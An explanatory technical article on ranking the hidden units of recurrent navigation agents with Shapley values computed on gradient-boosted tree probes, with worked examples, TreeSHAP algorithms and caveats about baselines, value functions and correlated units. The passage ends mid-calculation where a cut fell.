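# Using SHAP to find which hidden units of a trained agent matter for predicting a concept

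## Agents, hidden units, probes and Shapley values

SHAP ranking of hidden units identifies which numbers in a trained agent's memory help predict a concept that people can name, such as whether the object the agent is searching for is in view. A researcher trains a second model, called a probe, to predict the concept from those numbers, then divides the probe's prediction among them using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for agents that navigate simulated rooms and names it iSEE.

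### The agent and its memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that takes a series of actions and learns from rewards which ones to choose. The agents discussed here move through simulated rooms. Their task is either ObjectNav, finding an object of a named type such as a bowl, or PointNav, reaching a given coordinate. At every time step the agent receives one camera frame. A convolutional network (a network designed for images) turns the frame into a list of numbers, and a separate layer turns the goal into another list. Both lists go into a recurrent layer, and a final linear layer converts that layer's output into a probability for each action, such as moving ahead or turning left.

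The recurrent layer in the agents of Dwivedi and colleagues is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which holds 512 numbers. "Unit" on its own means one of these numbers, even though the name of the whole layer also contains the word. The hidden state consists of all the units at one time step. At each step, the GRU computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the encoded frame and goal, and learned gates control how much of each old value is kept.

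Suppose the agent passes a bowl, then turns to face a blank wall. The encoder's output depends only on the current frame, so it contains no information about the bowl. The network's weights stay fixed during an episode, so they can't store that information either, and the final layer's only input is the current hidden state. The bowl can therefore affect the next action only if information about it was passed from one hidden state to the next.

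An agent can depend heavily on this memory. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) tested "blind" agents that received only the goal coordinates and their own position and heading. Their recurrent layers were LSTMs, an older relative of the GRU. The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in unfamiliar houses. When the researchers rebuilt the memory at each step from the latest observation alone, success fell to nearly zero. Performance improved as the memory covered more steps, up to about a thousand. A sighted agent probably needs memory less, since it can see obstacles that a blind agent can only remember.

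### Concepts and their labels

A concept is a property of the agent or its surroundings that people can name and a program can compute. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a study of a chess-playing network, defines a concept as a function that someone writes in advance and that takes the network's input and returns a number. For example, the function could return 1 if the side to play has both its bishops and 0 otherwise.

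For an agent with memory, the current input is not enough to label every concept. Distance from the starting point depends on the past, and some concepts concern the future. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One of their concepts was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square. They could label this concept only after the episode had ended.

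People have to label photographs for concepts, but a simulator already has the information needed for labels because it tracks every object in order to draw the next frame. Dwivedi and colleagues trained their agents in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms that returns a record after every action. According to the *Environment State* page of its documentation, the record gives the agent's position and rotation, each object's distance from the camera, and whether each object is visible. A separate query lists every position the agent can reach. The agent receives none of this information; the researcher stores it with the hidden state from the same step.

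The simulator's labels follow its programmers' definitions, which can differ from ordinary usage. AI2-THOR marks an object as visible only if part of it is in the frame, an unobstructed ray from the camera reaches it, and it is within a set distance, by default 1.5 metres. A television in plain sight across the room therefore counts as not visible. A probe trained on this label predicts something closer to "in view and nearby", and a unit that tracks distance could help it as much as a unit that responds to the object's appearance.

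### What a probe can show

To build a probe, a researcher runs the agent, records the hidden state and the label at each step, fits a separate model to predict the label from the hidden state, and scores that model on episodes it has not seen. The agent does not change. Wijmans and colleagues trained a probe on the memory of blind agents that had no collision sensor, and it predicted with 98% accuracy whether an action had ended in a collision, compared with 50% for guessing.

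Their linear probe multiplied each unit's activation by a weight and added up the results, so it could succeed only if the concept varied along a single direction in the hidden state. A non-linear probe, such as a small neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, can also use combinations of units, for example when one unit matters only if another is high. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the more a probe can compute, the harder it is to tell whether the network encodes the concept or the probe has computed it from other features.

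Good accuracy on unseen episodes shows that this kind of probe can predict the concept from the hidden state. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) collects three reasons from earlier work for caution about reading more into this result: an expressive probe can learn the task by itself, probes already reach high accuracy on networks with random weights, and a network need not use the information that a probe can decode from it.

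A probe can score well because it has enough capacity to learn the labels itself, or because the concept is already easy to read from the agent's input. Baselines help check for both. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which the researcher replaces the real labels with random ones. If the probe does almost as well on those, its score on the real labels is weak evidence that the hidden units encode the concept. Bush and colleagues trained a second set of linear probes on the raw puzzle board. The probes on the agent's hidden layers did far better, so the agent's processing must have made the concept easier for a linear probe to read than in the input.

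Garg proposes placing each score between a floor, the best score possible from some simple set of inputs, and a ceiling, the best score possible from everything the network received. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies and probed them for a statistic that the pooling requires. When the data changed, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This drop need not mean that the representation was damaged, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about four fifths of the distance between floor and ceiling. For a navigation agent, a sensible floor would be the best score possible from the current frame and goal, without memory. Scores for target visibility may not rise far above that floor, since the current frame is nearly enough to determine whether the target is visible, but scores for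 distance from the starting point could.

A probe can also score highly by detecting a property closely related to the concept. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies the grammatical category of words with 85% accuracy but may only be detecting which word is present. Similarly, a probe for target visibility could be detecting target distance, or the reverse.

None of these comparisons shows whether the agent uses the information. A hidden state can hold information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probing as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. They also warn that low probe accuracy doesn't prove the information is absent, because the probe may be too weak to extract it.

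### The Shapley value

A probe with 512 inputs combines them into one prediction. Dividing credit for that prediction among the inputs is a version of the economic problem of dividing a joint payoff, and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953.

Suppose Ana earns $10 a day alone, Ben earns $20 alone, and together they earn $50. If each were paid what they add to the other's earnings, Ana would get $30 and Ben $40, for a total of $70, which is more than they earn together. Shapley's solution is to average what each partner adds on joining, over every possible order of joining.

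| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | $10 | $40 |
| Ben, then Ana | $30 | $20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $20 | $30 |

The Shapley value measures a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" (Shapley, 1967, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*). A coalition is any subset of the players, and the value function gives what each coalition earns. One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a left and a right glove sell for $1 as a pair and are worthless singly. With one owner of each, both get 50 cents. If a second owner of a right glove joins, the owner of the left glove gets 67 cents and the two owners of right gloves get 17 cents each, because either can replace the other. The example is relevant here because hidden units can also duplicate one another.

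The Shapley value has four properties, and Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, state them as axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares. In a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats, any two parties form a majority, so each of the three has a Shapley value of one third.
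- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined payoff is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all of them. Nullity is there for a reason, since splitting everything equally would satisfy the rest.

SHAP applies the same rule to a predictive model. The players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its prediction for one example. Suppose a probe predicts a 0.9 chance that the target is visible at a certain time step, and a 0.3 chance when none of the units' values are known. The 512 units' shares then add up to the difference of 0.6, and some may be negative. Unlike the business, which can open without Ben, a probe that expects 512 numbers cannot run on 511, so the researcher has to choose a value function that defines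 what it means for a unit to be missing. The number of coalitions also doubles with every added player, so a hidden state of this size has 2<sup>512</sup> of them, too many to list. Exact values can still be computed for probes that consist of decision trees, without listing every coalition.

### Observations or hidden units

When SHAP is applied to agents, the players are usually features of what the agent observes, such as a position or a speed, rather than hidden units. The payoff is the output of the agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions. *ReShap* (2026) is a recent example. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, lists SHAP among the methods that researchers first used to explain classifiers and later applied to agents.

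For some years researchers applied Shapley values to reinforcement learning agents without a clear account of what the values meant. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) provided one. It gives the example of an agent at a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. The agent turns left if it observes a road sign and right otherwise. Shapley values for the policy rightly give the sign a large share because it determines the turn, even though it contributes nothing to how well the agent performs.

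Using the agent's own estimate of future reward as the payoff does not solve the problem. In a small grid where the best move is always north, Beechey and colleagues found that the y coordinate got a Shapley value of −0.5 in one square, only because knowing it lowers the predicted reward from 8.5 to 8. The agent would go north and collect 8 either way. To measure a feature's contribution to performance, they worked out how the agent would act without that feature and compared the rewards it would collect with and without it. *BXRL* (2026) describes this version as identifying which observation features the agent relies on most for its performance. The general framework, SVERL, distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. The computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of features, so *Approximating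 Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate them instead.

When SHAP ranks hidden units for a concept, the players are the 512 units and the payoff is a probe's prediction of a label, rather than an action or a reward. In the earlier example, the agent has passed the bowl and faces the wall, so SHAP over the current frame can give credit only to pixels of wall. Applied to the hidden state, SHAP can pick out units from which a probe recovers the distance to the bowl, if such units exist. But it doesn't show how those units affect the agent's next turn, because the probe is not part of the agent. The gap between behaviour and performance in the road sign example is, if anything, wider here.

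Showing that an agent stores a concept in certain units and uses it from there requires answering three questions. The first is whether a probe can decode the concept from the hidden state better than the baselines do. The second is which units the probe relies on, which Shapley values address. The third is whether the agent relies on those units when it acts, which can only be settled by changing the running agent. Dwivedi and colleagues, who acknowledge that SHAP "does not imply causality", therefore went on to switch units off.

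## How SHAP ranks hidden units for a concept, step by step

After fitting a probe, a researcher computes a SHAP value for every unit at every held-out time step, then averages the absolute values for each unit. The units that move the probe's output most rank highest. A plot of the individual SHAP values shows whether a high activation pushes the output up or down.

### Recording hidden states and labels

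To collect hidden states, Dwivedi and colleagues first had a person steer through the rooms, exploring them fully and making deliberate collisions and detours. They then forced eight agents along these routes and recorded their GRUs. They didn't let the agents choose their own routes because capable agents vary their routes little, rarely collide and rarely return to places they have already visited, so the recordings would contain few examples of the events of interest. Four of the agents had completed training, and four had untrained recurrent layers and served as baselines. The 59 training episodes gave about 28,000 time steps, and 42 validation episodes gave about 20,000 more.

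Recording the agents' hidden states along the same routes makes the agents comparable, but the agents did not choose those routes. A unit that matters mainly when an agent follows its own plan might therefore look unimportant. The Allen Institute for AI's *iSEE* code repository includes the recorded activations and labels, so other researchers can fit different probes to the same data.

The labels cover the target's distance, direction and visibility, the agent's distance and direction from its starting point, whether it has been in its present position before, and which nearby points it can reach. To label reachability, Dwivedi and colleagues placed 36 points around the agent, spaced every 30 degrees on three circles with radii of 2, 4 and 6 grid steps. A point counts as reachable if the nearest position the agent can stand on is within about 0.7 of a grid step. Each point is a separate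 concept with its own probe, so one probe predicts, for example, whether there is free floor two steps straight ahead.

### Fitting the probe

The probes in iSEE are gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether unit 10 is above 0.3, and each path ends at a leaf that holds a number. In gradient boosting, the first tree makes a rough prediction, and each later tree is fitted to the errors that remain after the trees before it. The probe's output is the sum of the numbers from all the trees.

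For a continuous concept such as target distance, Dwivedi and colleagues trained the trees to minimise squared error, and the sum is the predicted distance. For a yes/no concept such as target visibility, they used logistic loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, and the sum is the log-odds of "yes", ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The trees had a depth of 10, so each route has at most ten tests and each tree at most 1,024 leaves. Training and evaluation took 8 seconds on one graphics card.

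Dwivedi and colleagues chose trees because they can represent non-linear relations and still allow exact SHAP values. A simulation by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, supports the choice. They made up an outcome that depended only on a person's age and body mass index, and gradually made the relation to body mass index more curved. Even moderate curvature led a linear model to put weight on irrelevant inputs, and it could do so while still predicting as accurately as boosted trees. A linear probe on hidden units could likewise rank irrelevant units highly while still predicting the concept accurately.

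If a probe on an untrained agent scores equally well on the validation episodes, a ranking says little about what the trained agent learned.

### What the probe outputs when units are missing

The value function v(S) is the probe's expected output at a given time step when only the units in coalition S have known values. It equals the probe's actual output when S contains every unit and the probe's average output when S is empty.

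TreeSHAP, the algorithm that computes SHAP values for trees, offers two ways to calculate v(S). The interventional value function uses a background set of recorded hidden states. It keeps the units in S at their current values, takes the others from a background state, runs the probe on the mixture, and averages the outputs over the background set. The path-dependent value function uses the training sample counts at each branch instead of a background set. If a tree tests a unit in S, the calculation follows the branch that matches the unit's value; otherwise it follows both branches and weights their outputs by the share of training samples that went each way.

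It is unclear which of these versions produced the published iSEE rankings, because neither the paper nor the repository's instructions name one. Dwivedi and colleagues define v(S) as an estimated expectation given the known units, but Lundberg and colleagues use the same notation for the path-dependent version. According to its documentation, the SHAP library now uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. An older edition also gives path-dependent as the default without background data, so if the iSEE script supplied none, it probably used the path-dependent version.

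The ambiguity matters because the choice of value function can change the ranking. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call it "often the most consequential modelling choice" in methods that use Shapley values.

### The Shapley formula

Let M be the number of units. A unit's Shapley value is the change it makes to the expected output when it becomes known, averaged over all M! orders R in which the units can become known:

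φ<sub>i</sub> = (1/M!) Σ<sub>R</sub> [v(P<sub>R,i</sub> ∪ {i}) − v(P<sub>R,i</sub>)]

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the Shapley value of unit i, and P<sub>R,i</sub> is the set of units that come before i in order R. Many orders put the same units before i and differ only in how they arrange them, so it is possible to group the terms by coalition:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

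The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the units in which those in S come first and i comes next.

The appendix of the iSEE paper correctly defines the Shapley value as an average over orders, but the main text describes it as an average over all possible subsets. Taken literally, with equal weight for every subset, the main text's description gives the Banzhaf value. Banzhaf values need not add up to the difference between the probe's output and its average.

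### An example with three units

Suppose a hidden state has three units, h1, h2 and h3, each either 0 or 1. Units h1 and h2 are independent, and each is 1 half the time. Unit h3 always equals h1. The probe is a single tree that tests only h1 and h2, and outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Four hidden states can occur, all equally often: (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). They form the background set. The time step to explain is (1,1,1), where the tree outputs 1. The interventional values are:

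- v(none) = 0.25, because the tree outputs 1 for one of the four background states.
- v(h1) = 0.5. With h1 held at 1, the tree outputs 1 whenever the background state has h2 = 1, which is half the time.
- v(h2) = 0.5, by the same reasoning with h1 and h2 exchanged.
- v(h1, h2) = 1, because the tree has everything it tests.

Adding h3 to any of these coalitions changes nothing. For example, v(h3) is 0.25 and v(h1, h3) is 0.5. The three units can become known in six orders:

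| Order | h1 adds | h2 adds | h3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h1, h3, h2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h2, h1, h3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| h2, h3, h1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| h3, h1, h2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h3, h2, h1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

The attributions add up to 0.75, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 0.25. The formula over subsets gives the same result. For h1, the coalitions to consider are the empty one, {h2}, {h3} and {h2, h3}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

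φ<sub>h1</sub> = (1/3)(0.25) + (1/6)(0.5) + (1/6)(0.25) + (1/3)(0.5) = 0.375

SHAP gives h1 and h2 equal credit because it averages over orders. An older shortcut, the Saabas method, uses only the order in which the tree tests its inputs. If the tree tests h1 first, the expected output rises from 0.25 to 0.5 at the first test and from 0.5 to 1 at the second, so h1 gets 0.25 and h2 gets 0.5. If the tree tested h2 first, its predictions would be the same, but h1 would get 0.5 and h2 would get 0.25.

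Unit h3 gets a SHAP value of zero, although a tree could have tested h3 instead of h1 and predicted just as well. With the interventional value function, SHAP gives credit only to units that this probe uses. A value function that accounted for the link between h1 and h3 would give h3 some of the credit.

### Computing the values for 512 units

With 512 units, the sum over subsets has 2<sup>511</sup> terms for each unit. Applying the formula directly to a tree ensemble would take O(TL2<sup>M</sup>) time, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, and M the number of units. The TreeSHAP algorithm, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, computes the exact values in O(TLD<sup>2</sup>) time, where D is the maximum tree depth.

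Since the probe's output is a sum over trees and Shapley values are additive, TreeSHAP can handle each tree, and each leaf within a tree, separately and add up the results. A leaf adds its value to the output only if every test on the path to it sends the input toward it, so units not used in those tests get no credit from that leaf. In a tree of depth 10, this leaves at most ten units per leaf, and therefore at most 1,024 coalitions.

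TreeSHAP pools all coalitions of the same size, so it doesn't have to list even those coalitions individually. This works because a coalition's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size. As the algorithm moves down a branch, it keeps one running total for each size. At each test, coalitions that include the tested unit go entirely down the branch that matches the unit's value, while coalitions that lack it split between the two branches in the same proportions as the training samples did. The EXTEND operation updates the totals after each test, and the UNWIND operation reverses an update. If a branch tests the same unit twice, the algorithm unwinds the earlier update first, so the unit counts only once.

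At a leaf, the algorithm unwinds one unit at a time to get the total weight of the coalitions without that unit. The formula uses this weight to calculate the unit's credit.

In the three-unit tree, only the leaf for h1 = h2 = 1 has a nonzero value, which is 1. To compute the credit for h1, TreeSHAP unwinds h1 from the path, which leaves only h2. The coalitions with and without h2 each have a weight of 1/2. All of the weight reaches the leaf when h2 is in the coalition and half does when it isn't, for a total of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Knowing h1 raises the share that passes the h1 test from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Multiplying the total by this gain and the leaf's value gives h1 a credit of 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.375. This is the path-dependent calculation, and the interventional one gives the same result for this tree.

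Unwinding one unit takes up to about D operations, and each leaf has up to D units to unwind, so each leaf takes up to about D<sup>2</sup> operations. For a full tree of depth 10, this is roughly 100,000 operations per explained time step. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

The interventional version of TreeSHAP compares the explained state with one background state at a time. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gave the first detailed proof that it works. The algorithm follows both states down the tree. If they take the same branch at a test, it doesn't matter which state supplies the tested unit's value. If they take different branches, the algorithm explores both and records which state must supply that value for each. Only one combination of these choices leads to each leaf it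 reaches, so for each leaf the long sum shrinks to one term per unit.

For the state (1,1,1), the four background states give:

| Background state | Tested units that differ | Credit to h1 | Credit to h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | h1 and h2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,1,0) | h1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | h2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1,1) | none | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With R background states, this takes O(TRL) time. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background states, and the SHAP documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000. Using all of the iSEE training data as background would take a lot of computation, since 20,000 explained steps and 28,000 background states make 560 million pairs. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), the computation in newer algorithms grows with the sum of these two numbers instead of their product.

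Path-dependent SHAP is still the more widely used version, and it has become faster. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses the fact that a Shapley value is also an average over probabilities. Suppose every other unit is known with probability p. In the three-unit example, h1 then adds 0.25 + 0.25p on average, and averaging this over all p from 0 to 1 gives 0.375 again. Larger trees give a longer polynomial, but evaluating it at eight values of p was accurate to the limits of ordinary computer arithmetic. On 12 benchmark models, the method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. XGBoost, the library that iSEE used for its probes, has adopted it. The SHAP library passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost's own code, so a researcher who repeats the iSEE analysis with current software may be using the new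 algorithm without knowing it.

### Other kinds of probe

A small neural network used as a probe has no tree leaves from which to compute Shapley values exactly, so researchers usually have to estimate them. One way is to draw random orders of the units, fill in the units' actual values one at a time in each order, and average how much each unit changes the probe's prediction. Halving the estimation error takes four times as many orders.

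KernelSHAP draws random coalitions instead. It calculates v(S) for each and fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which units S contains. If the coalitions are weighted correctly, with very small and very large ones weighted most, the regression's coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

Both methods work for any probe, but they are slow and noisy. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that low-noise estimates for a medical model with 333 inputs and about 10,000 patient visits would take almost two days of processor time. A hidden state has more units than that, and many of them may have such similar SHAP values that sampling noise alone can change their order. A practical reason to use trees is that their SHAP values can be computed exactly, which avoids this problem.

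### From time steps to a ranking

A SHAP value belongs to one unit at one time step. To rank the units, Dwivedi and colleagues average the absolute values over all validation steps. The three-unit example shows why they need absolute values:

| Hidden state | Tree's output | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
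| (1,1,1) | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Without them, the positive and negative values cancel and all three units look irrelevant. With them, h1 and h2 tie for first place.

XGBoost can also rank inputs without SHAP, by gain, which is the total reduction in training error from all the tests on an input. Gain is quicker to compute but can be misleading. Lundberg and colleagues compared two small trees that scored a patient's illness from fever and cough. The first gave a high score only if both were present. The second also added 10 points for a cough, which made cough matter more. But cough's gain fell below fever's, because the second tree tested cough first and tests near the top of a tree tend to get less credit. The average absolute SHAP value correctly ranked cough above fever.

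Averaging can still hide large but rare effects. A unit that shifts the output by 2 at one time step in a hundred has the same average as a unit that shifts it by 0.02 at every step. The first unit could be more interesting for a concept like target visibility, which may be true in only a small share of frames.

The ranking also depends on the scale of the SHAP values. For target distance, they are in units of distance. For yes/no concepts, the SHAP library by default explains an XGBoost probe in log-odds. If the predicted probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the log-odds rise from −0.85 to 2.20, so the SHAP values for that rise add up to 3.05, not 0.6. In log-odds, a change from 0.98 to 0.998 is about as large as a change from 0.5 to 0.91, so time steps where the probe is already nearly certain can have a large influence on the ranking. The library can also explain probabilities directly,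 but only with the interventional value function.

### Reading signs from a beeswarm plot

Averaging absolute SHAP values discards their sign, which a beeswarm plot shows. The plot has one row for each of the top units, in ranked order. Each dot is one validation time step, and its horizontal position is the unit's SHAP value at that step. Its colour shows whether the unit's activation was low or high. Dots that would overlap are stacked vertically, so a row is thicker where many time steps have similar SHAP values.

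In the iSEE plot for target visibility, unit 10's dots show high activations on the right and low activations on the left, so a high value of unit 10 pushes the probe towards "visible". Unit 477 shows the reverse pattern. A long thin tail means a unit has a strong effect at a few time steps, which the average would hide. If high and low activations appear on both sides, the unit's effect may depend on the values of other units, or it may rise and then fall as the activation grows.

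Dwivedi and colleagues describe unit 10 as positively correlated with target visibility, but the SHAP plot shows how the unit's activation relates to its effect on the probe's output. The two relationships usually have the same sign, but they may differ when a probe has many overlapping inputs, because it can use one unit to correct for another. An easy check is to compare the unit's average activation when the target is in view and when it is out of view.

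### Output and accuracy

The iSEE paper describes its SHAP values inconsistently. In the main text, they reflect how adding a unit changes the model's "prediction capability", which suggests accuracy. In the appendix, they are defined as a change in the model's output. The appendix definition matches standard SHAP, because the calculation uses the probe and the hidden states but not the labels of the time steps it explains.

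Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, developed SAGE, a method that divides a model's accuracy among its inputs, which here are the hidden units. SAGE keeps the Shapley formula but defines v(S) as the amount by which the probe's average error falls when it has the units in S, compared with always predicting the average. A unit's SAGE value is its share of the total reduction in error, and it can be negative if the unit makes predictions worse. If the probe is the best possible and error is measured by logistic loss, the value reflects how much information the unit adds about the concept beyond what other units provide.

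The three-unit tree shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the concept really is true exactly when h1 and h2 are both 1. Always predicting 0.25 gives an average squared error of 0.1875. Knowing only h1 or only h2 reduces the error to 0.125, and knowing both reduces it to 0. h1 and h2 each get a SAGE value of 0.094 when missing units are filled in from the background set.

Now suppose that on new episodes the concept is true a quarter of the time but is independent of the hidden state. The tree and the hidden states are unchanged, so the SHAP values are too, and h1 and h2 still lead the ranking with 0.25 each. Their SAGE values drop to −0.094 each, because using them now makes the predictions worse than a constant guess. A SHAP ranking therefore has to come with the probe's score on held-out episodes.

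SAGE values also equal the average of SHAP values computed for the probe's error at each time step, and the SHAP library can compute these per-step values for trees from the labels and a background set. Lundberg and colleagues applied this method to a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, after deliberately swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share of the error that SHAP assigned to one of the rooms rose clearly when the swap began. The same calculation on a navigation probe could identify units that help predict a concept in the training rooms but increase the probe's error in new ones.

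## Theory: what the ranking assumes about linearity and independence

### Linear and non-linear probes

Dwivedi and colleagues list "no linearity assumptions between concepts and hidden units" among the contributions of iSEE. Some earlier studies of agents in simulated rooms decoded concepts with linear probes, which fail on some simple combinations of units. Suppose two units are each high half the time, independently, and the target is visible exactly when one is high and the other is low. The best-fitting linear probe gives both units a weight of zero and predicts a 50% chance that the target is visible at every step, while a decision tree with two levels of tests is always right.

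Trees have their own bias because each split uses a single unit. A tree divides the space of hidden states into rectangular boxes and outputs one number for each box (Filom, Miroshnikov et al., *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, 2023). This works well for a concept that depends on whether a few units pass certain thresholds, but badly for one stored as the average of 50 noisy units, because the trees have to approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps. A linear probe handles that case easily, so a low score from a tree probe may only mean that the concept is spread over many units.

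A flexible probe may compute a concept that the agent never computes. Imagine an agent in a corridor with one unit that tracks its own position and another that tracks the target's. Boosted trees can predict the distance between them fairly well by comparing the two units, even if nothing in the agent makes that comparison. SHAP would then rank both units highly for target distance. The ranking would describe the probe correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent computes the distance. Dwivedi and colleagues found a likely case of this in PointNav agents with untrained recurrent layers, where their probes could still predict which nearby points were reachable. Random recurrent weights still pass on information about the image and the goal, and the probe can compute reachability from that information.

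A linear probe is also worth trying because the agent's final layer scores each action with a weighted sum of the units. This layer could immediately use anything a linear probe can decode. It could not use the one-high-one-low pattern, because no choice of weights makes a score rise exactly when the two units differ. The agent could still use that pattern one step later, since the GRU's gates apply non-linear functions to weighted sums of the old hidden state. A linear probe may therefore miss information that the agent uses, and a tree probe may find information that it doesn't use.

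Fitting both kinds of probe takes little compute. If they score about the same, there is little reason to suspect that the trees computed the concept themselves. If the trees score much higher, the ranking needs more caution and a control task becomes more important.

### Interactions between units

Even when the probe is non-linear, the explanation is additive. SHAP writes the output as an average plus one number per unit, so it has to divide any joint effect among the units involved. For a probe with only two inputs, i and j, the Shapley formula simplifies to:

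φ<sub>i</sub> = ½[v(i, j) − v(none)] + ½[v(i) − v(j)]

With two units, each gets half of the total change, plus or minus half the difference between the changes the units produce alone. Filom and colleagues derive the same split for models in which every tree tests at most two inputs.

The table applies the formula to two probes, with h1 and h2 again independent and each equal to 1 with probability 0.5. One probe outputs the average of the two units. The other outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, as in the visibility example.

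| h1, h2 | Average: output | SHAP of h1, h2 | Exactly one: output | SHAP of h1, h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |

The average absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for both units in both probes, so the two probes produce identical rankings. But the units are informative on their own only in the first probe. In the second, knowing one unit leaves the expected output at 0.5, and whichever unit becomes known second gets credit for the whole change.

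A beeswarm plot would show the difference, because high activations of h1 would all lie on the right for the average probe and on both sides for the other. The plot doesn't show which other unit is responsible, and Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that iSEE cannot explain how several units jointly predict a concept. For tree probes, the SHAP library can also compute interaction values, which assign credit to pairs of units. A hidden state of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, so a researcher would normally compute these values only for the few units at the top of the ranking.

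### SHAP values of a linear probe

A linear probe outputs b + Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, where x<sub>i</sub> is the activation of unit i, w<sub>i</sub> is its weight and b is a constant. Under the interventional value function, adding unit i to a coalition replaces its mean μ<sub>i</sub> with its actual value x<sub>i</sub>. The expected output changes by the same amount whichever units are already known, so averaging over orders has no effect:

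φ<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>)

A unit's SHAP value is its weight × (current value − mean), so a unit with a weight of 2, a mean of 0.1 and a current value of 0.4 has a SHAP value of 0.6. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula, which holds however strongly the units are correlated. For a yes/no concept, the SHAP values are in log-odds.

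The weight w<sub>i</sub> is also the gradient of the output with respect to unit i, so for a linear probe, interventional SHAP equals gradient times input, with the input measured from its mean. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the current input. Because a linear probe's gradient is constant, this method gives the same values as SHAP if the baseline is the mean hidden state.

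For a linear probe, a unit's average absolute SHAP value is the size of its weight times its average distance from its mean, so a researcher can rank the units without SHAP software. Ranking by weight alone could mislead, because a unit with a large weight may hardly vary. Tree probes have no such shortcut. Their output is constant inside each box-shaped region of activation space and jumps at the edges, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't be used in place of a weight.

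### A unit that copies another

In the three-unit example of the previous section, h1 and h2 are independent, h3 always equals h1, and the tree tests only h1 and h2. Both versions of TreeSHAP give h3 no credit. But knowing h3 still helps predict the tree's output, because h3 has the same value as h1.

The conditional value function takes this into account. It defines v(S) as the average output over those recorded states in which the units in S have their current values. For the state (1,1,1), two coalitions change: v(h3) rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and v(h2, h3) rises from 0.5 to 1. With the same coalition weights as before, the credit of h3 is:

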